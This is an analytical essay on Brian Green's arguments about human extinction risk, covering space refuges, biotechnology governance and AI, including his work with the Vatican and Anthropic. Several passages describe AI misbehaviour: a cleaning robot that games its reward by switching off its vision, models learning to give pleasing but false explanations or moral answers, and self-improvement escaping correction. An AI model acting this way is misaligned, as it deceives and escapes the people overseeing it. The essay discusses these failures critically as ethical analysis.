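Green concludes that people ought to settle other worlds, and quickly. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why we Should Terraform the Galaxy* reports his view that "self-preservation should be humankind's first ethical priority". In Santa Clara University's *Space*, he says he would start with the Moon, which has no life to contaminate and could serve as a back-up "for much less cost and risk" than Mars.

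The step from the first premise to the second is doubtful. Nobody can keep a promise without being alive, but it doesn't follow that staying alive matters more than every promise. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, makes this objection with a story about Bea, an explorer stranded on a planet of gentle, intelligent creatures that have no concept of morality. Her brain waves are killing them, so she lets herself die, although she is the only moral agent there and can't know whether any humans survive elsewhere. In his textbook *Space Ethics*, Green calls it "logically incoherent" to want humanity gone because it is evil. Bea's choice is coherent, and Stoner compares her to a soldier who falls on a grenade to save friends.

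Stoner also argues that people should prefer an early extinction, because they too are destroying the living things they value. This argument is much less convincing. In one version of the story, Bea could learn to think differently and live harmlessly, and for that version Stoner says only that she must change or die. People on Earth could also change, even if their record is poor. Green can still say that survival matters enormously, but he needs a better argument for putting it first.

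In *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, Schwartz (2020) raises a practical objection to the third premise. He accepts in principle a duty to settle space for long-term survival, but argues that settlements won't be effective for that purpose in the foreseeable future. He would put scientific exploration first. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth, and that a settlement able to survive without Earth has an even chance of failing for unrelated reasons. The settlement would reduce the chance of extinction to 0.5%. But if it depended on supplies from Earth, the settlers would die too, and the chance would still be 1%.

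Space settlement might even increase the danger. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, reviews *Space Ethics* alongside *Dark Skies*, in which Daniel Deudney warns that states could turn asteroids into weapons and that a Mars colony might one day fight the Earth. If expansion raised the risk on Earth from 1% to 2%, it would cancel the whole benefit of the back-up in the example. Milligan doubts that things will go so badly. Aiming an asteroid is difficult, and the technology for it could also deflect one. He is probably right that Deudney is too confident about the future, but the hope of a back-up is a poor reason to hurry settlement if settlement might add to the risk.

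### The Church, the crossbow and international law

Green finds a duty for the Catholic Church in *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment. Quoting his predecessor Benedict XVI, Francis writes that the Church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction". Green takes self-destruction to include extinction, and names synthetic biology among the threats. He wants Catholics to be "especially zealous" in reducing these dangers and preparing for them, and to support space settlement, as monasteries once preserved civilisation in remote places. This is a fair stretch of a passage about caring for nature, because the letter also mentions biological weapons and warns of the power that biotechnology and knowledge of DNA give to a few people.

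The Church has universities and hospitals through which it could act, and Green has worked with the Vatican on AI. But it lacks the power to enforce a rule, as Green's own example of the crossbow ban shows. According to *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of medieval Catholic thought on war, the canon of 1139 also forbade ordinary bows in fights between Christians, and it seems to have had little effect. Green sees later treaties as successors to the ban, including the Strasbourg Agreement of 1675, which outlawed poisoned weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Strasbourg Agreement came more than five centuries after the ban, so it may owe little to it. The comparison is also discouraging because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

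Green wrote in 2017 that "our organizational scale must match our task", and professional societies and national funders fall short of that, because a laboratory in a country with lax rules can endanger everyone. Baum and Wilson argued in 2013 for an international regime covering all of bioengineering, because no existing regime fits the field neatly. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention doesn't cover laboratory accidents. The Convention on Biological Diversity is about protecting nature, and its Cartagena Protocol is mainly about moving modified organisms safely between countries. A single regime would close those gaps in law, but it would also need inspectors, and governments willing to admit them, to work better than the crossbow ban did.

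## How does the argument carry over to Green's thinking on AI?

In his August 2020 essay *Ethics Is More Important than Technology*, Green applies the argument directly to AI. He writes that with the most powerful technologies "no finite benefit can justify risking an infinite loss", citing "Little Prevention, Less Cure", and then turns to AI, which he calls "the ultimate dual use technology". According to his citation, he wrote the cited paper for a workshop on the societal aspects of synthetic biology at Arizona State University in November 2014, so the argument about infinite loss is probably older than his 2016 paper. Green told the podcast host Mark Labberton that he started working more on AI around 2016.

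### From misuse to machines that build themselves

In his June 2017 essay on risk, Green listed AI with bioweapons among the man-made sources of catastrophe. He also thought AI might help people assess such risks and find efficient ways to reduce them. But he called it "mere mythology" to think that an "intelligence explosion" would produce a god-like AI that fixes everything. He could reject that promise of salvation and still think a very capable AI could be dangerous.

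A month later, in an interview with Camosy (2017), Green said he worried most about what people would do with AI, rather than about a sentient machine trying to kill them. If a military simulation recommended barbaric tactics as the most efficient way to win a war, commanders would be tempted to obey, and refusing might even seem illogical. Green wanted a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. He added that people with evil desires and efficient tools could cause human extinction, for instance through nuclear or biological war.

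In *Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Green (2018) states outright that AI "presents an existential risk to humanity", because it makes people more effective at whatever they choose to do. The paper also covers unintended failures. Green borrows five technical problems from AI researchers, who illustrate them with a cleaning robot. For example, if its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. Green adds that an AI might learn to lie about its reasons if people prefer pleasing explanations to accurate ones.

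Most of the 2020 essay is a talk from April 2019, with an added opening about GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model. In the essay, Green recalls asking AI researchers whether to release a program that could read as well as a clever high-school student. They thought it could read their emails for them, while Green thought of a government using it to read everyone's messages. The researchers replied that this would be illegal and, when he mentioned other countries, that it was beyond their control. Green concluded that ethics is the measure of every technology. He argues that developers should ask whether their work makes good easier and evil harder, and that if they refuse, the rest of society must regulate them. An old Latin maxim says that abuse does not take away use, so a murder committed with a kitchen knife is no reason to ban kitchen knives. Green accepts this for small technologies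 but not for those that could end humanity.

Green gives a longer list of hazards in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, an article from about the same time. He sees no reason why AI would stop improving once it reached the human level, and he points out that whenever *Homo sapiens* met another intelligent human species, the other species either merged with it or went extinct. He also worries about moral deskilling, meaning that people who let AI make their ethical and political decisions may get worse at making them. Airline pilots land by hand to avoid a similar loss of skill. Moral deskilling has no obvious equivalent in synthetic biology, and it is especially awkward for Green because he relies on human judgment for restraint.

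Green still put misuse first in comments that were online by late 2024. According to TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, he saw no clear way for an AI to develop a will of its own and attack humanity, and thought people were far more likely to use AI for dangerous ends, including making deadlier biological weapons. But he also said that AI-generated content poses an existential risk "already upon us" by distracting people from important issues. This stretches the term well beyond his usual sense of human extinction, because distraction may lead the public to handle a catastrophe badly but isn't an infinite loss in itself.

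The rule about infinite loss also doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, Green (2024) wants people to use AI to reduce the risk of extinction. He notes that some people would slow its development and others would speed it up, each believing their path makes survival more likely, and he says it is unclear who is right. To take invented figures, if other dangers carried a 2% chance of extinction this century and AI would halve it, developing AI would improve humanity's chances only if AI itself added a risk of less than about 1%. Green reads the Church's teaching as favouring caution, but he doesn't estimate either risk.

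By 2026 Green was saying more about AI systems themselves. In April he told Straus (2026) in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?* that AI would at some point be "superhumanly manipulative", and he called for a rule that every AI tool must identify itself as AI. In June, Christian reported Green's views on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor, in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*. Green fears "values lock-in", where every later version keeps the values of the first and people can no longer correct them. He also said self-improvement could "spiral out of control" and produce unfriendly versions.

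This is in tension with Green's claim a few weeks earlier, in the Decode39 interview *Man and AI?*, that an AI always works for someone, who remains responsible for it. That is true of a tool, but a system that nobody can correct doesn't work for anyone in the ordinary sense. Green could fairly reply that the people who started the process are still to blame, but blaming them wouldn't give anyone back control.

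### The four paths

In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Green describes four ways he works on the existential safety of AI. He calls only one of them adaptation, so reading the others as prevention is an interpretation.

| Path | What Green does | Prevention or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work | Works on immediate problems of AI risk and their solutions | Mainly prevention |
| Training | Teaches ethical tools to present and future practitioners, and to their teachers | Prevention |
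| Refuges | Promotes protected settlements on and off the Earth | Remedy |
| Cultural institutions | Helps the Vatican and other bodies to understand AI | Mainly prevention |

Training is the path with the most detail. Green helped write a handbook for companies that want to make ethical review a regular part of their work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* in mid-2026, he said that engineers decades out of college often remember their ethics class best. This is encouraging but anecdotal, and engineers who remember the class may not act on it. Green himself said that some companies suppress ethical thinking and that decisions often come down to "the bottom line".

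Refuges seem to offer less protection against AI than against disease. A virus can't reach a Moon base unless someone carries it there, but a hostile AI could attack through the base's computers and radio links. A refuge might still help if people used AI to start a nuclear or biological war, which is the kind of danger Green has stressed most. He doesn't distinguish between these two AI threats in the statement.

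The work with the Vatican grew out of questions that Pope Francis began asking his officials around 2018. Francis had Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop, find out who was building and studying AI, which led Tighe to Santa Clara. Straus recounts that this resulted in the AI Research Group, a network of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists. Green co-wrote the group's second book, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which is about whether people will still make their own choices. He has also joined the Minerva Dialogues between Vatican officials and technology leaders.

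Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, in May 2026. At the webinar, Green explained that the Church prefers to supply moral principles and let experts turn them into policy. This division makes sense because bishops know little about software, but it also means the Vatican can prevent a catastrophe only by persuading people who have the power to act.

### Is AI like an engineered organism?

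Green places both technologies under one principle, but he doesn't compare them in detail. The comparison here is analysis except where it names him.

Green sees biotechnology reaching more people, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* he says the trends behind AI's progress, such as larger data sets and more computing power, all centralise power. Both descriptions can be right, because building a leading AI model takes enormous resources and using one takes very few. A user also needs little of the tacit skill that holds back amateur biologists, at least for harms that a computer can do by itself. Unlike the thousand people in the earlier example, though, users of the same model are not independent. A safeguard added by the company that runs the model covers all of them at once, but a flaw in it exposes everyone.

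The clearest difference is that a company can withdraw an AI model, while nobody could recall a contagious organism. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Christian, Anthropic said the same day that it would remove both models for all users, though it called the order a misunderstanding and planned to restore access. Green thought it "better to be safe than sorry", but warned of government overreach because the order shut out even Anthropic's own foreign staff.

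A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't switch off copies that people have downloaded. The self-improving AI that Green fears would be even more like an organism, since it would produce new versions without human help. So his pessimism about cures applies to some kinds of AI and not to others, depending largely on how a company releases a model.

The power to restrict access is also more concentrated in AI. A few companies control the strongest models, and governments can act through them, as they can through the suppliers of synthetic DNA. In his 2020 essay, Green calls technologists the "first and best line of defense", because they understand the technology and are present when it is made. Self-restraint is more likely to work when fewer people have to exercise it, but concentration also lets those few people do a great deal of damage if they don't.

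Defenders can use the same tools as attackers in both fields. Green told Camosy that machine learning responds to cyberattacks much faster than people can. Synthetic biologists can speed up the design of vaccines, but factories must still make them and health workers give them, whereas a company can send out a software fix in hours. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Green observes that people are already too slow to take part in some decisions in cyberdefence and financial trading, and handing more of these decisions to machines would worsen the deskilling he fears.

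### AI help with dangerous biology

In AI and Faith's *Brian Green / Vatican Conference on AI and the Common Good*, an interview after a Vatican conference in September 2019, Green said existential risk was the mid-term issue that worried him most, especially where AI adds to the dangers of nuclear weapons and biotechnology. He said that with AI-powered synthetic biology, people would "learn better how to kill and destroy".

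Later evidence partly supports him. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology knowledge, on which OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, twice the average of expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities. But answering questions is easier than doing the work. In a trial in summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, against 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The novices' lack of tacit skill was apparently still an obstacle, but the trial is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

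Companies acted before the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. According to TechTarget, California and New York have since passed laws that require leading developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk. The American rules on synthetic DNA add a later check, because someone with expert advice may still need to buy the material.

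### Good people or well-built machines?

Green's main answer to AI risk is moral formation, the slow training of character through teaching and practice. Technical alignment instead tries to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, whoever they are. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Green discussed technical failures in 2018 and lists direct safety work among his four paths. But he told Decode39 that humanity will eventually destroy itself unless its ethics advances faster than its power to destroy, and no engineering method would meet that condition.

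An alignment researcher can object that virtue doesn't fix a badly specified goal. The cleaning robot could switch off its vision even if its designers were virtuous. Green's example of the Marshall Islands, ruined by well-meant technologies, supports this objection. Green can answer that a perfectly aligned AI would be just as useful to a tyrant. He attributes the ambition of "solving everything" to one AI researcher, and considers it morally neutral until someone says which problems deserve solving. His fear of values lock-in strengthens the reply, since people might get only one chance to choose well.

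Green's work with Anthropic combines the two approaches. In late March 2026, about 15 religious thinkers, including Green, met the company to discuss the written principles it uses to train its model, Claude. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports Green's understanding that the company can't write a rule for every case, so it tries to give Claude a disposition towards good behaviour. He thinks religious traditions can help because their members have thought for thousands of years about how to form moral agents.

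Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, would rather judge companies by their conduct and incentives than by their sincerity, and she worries that religious language makes leaders harder to question. Green told the magazine that the consultation was sincere "from what I can tell", but he isn't a detached observer. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I* notes that he reviewed Claude's principles and joined a court brief supporting Anthropic against the US government after the company refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

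Forming a model's character also raises a problem that Green identified in 2018. If an AI can learn to give the explanations people like, it can learn to give the moral answers they like, and its trainers might mistake those answers for evidence of good character. Parents and teachers face the same difficulty, but they can usually assume that a child's mind works roughly like their own. Green said at the Council on Foreign Relations webinar that language models, though built from human data, operate in ways that are "very alien". Anyone trying to give such a system a good character therefore needs technical tests of whether the training worked, including in situations where the model could gain by misbehaving.
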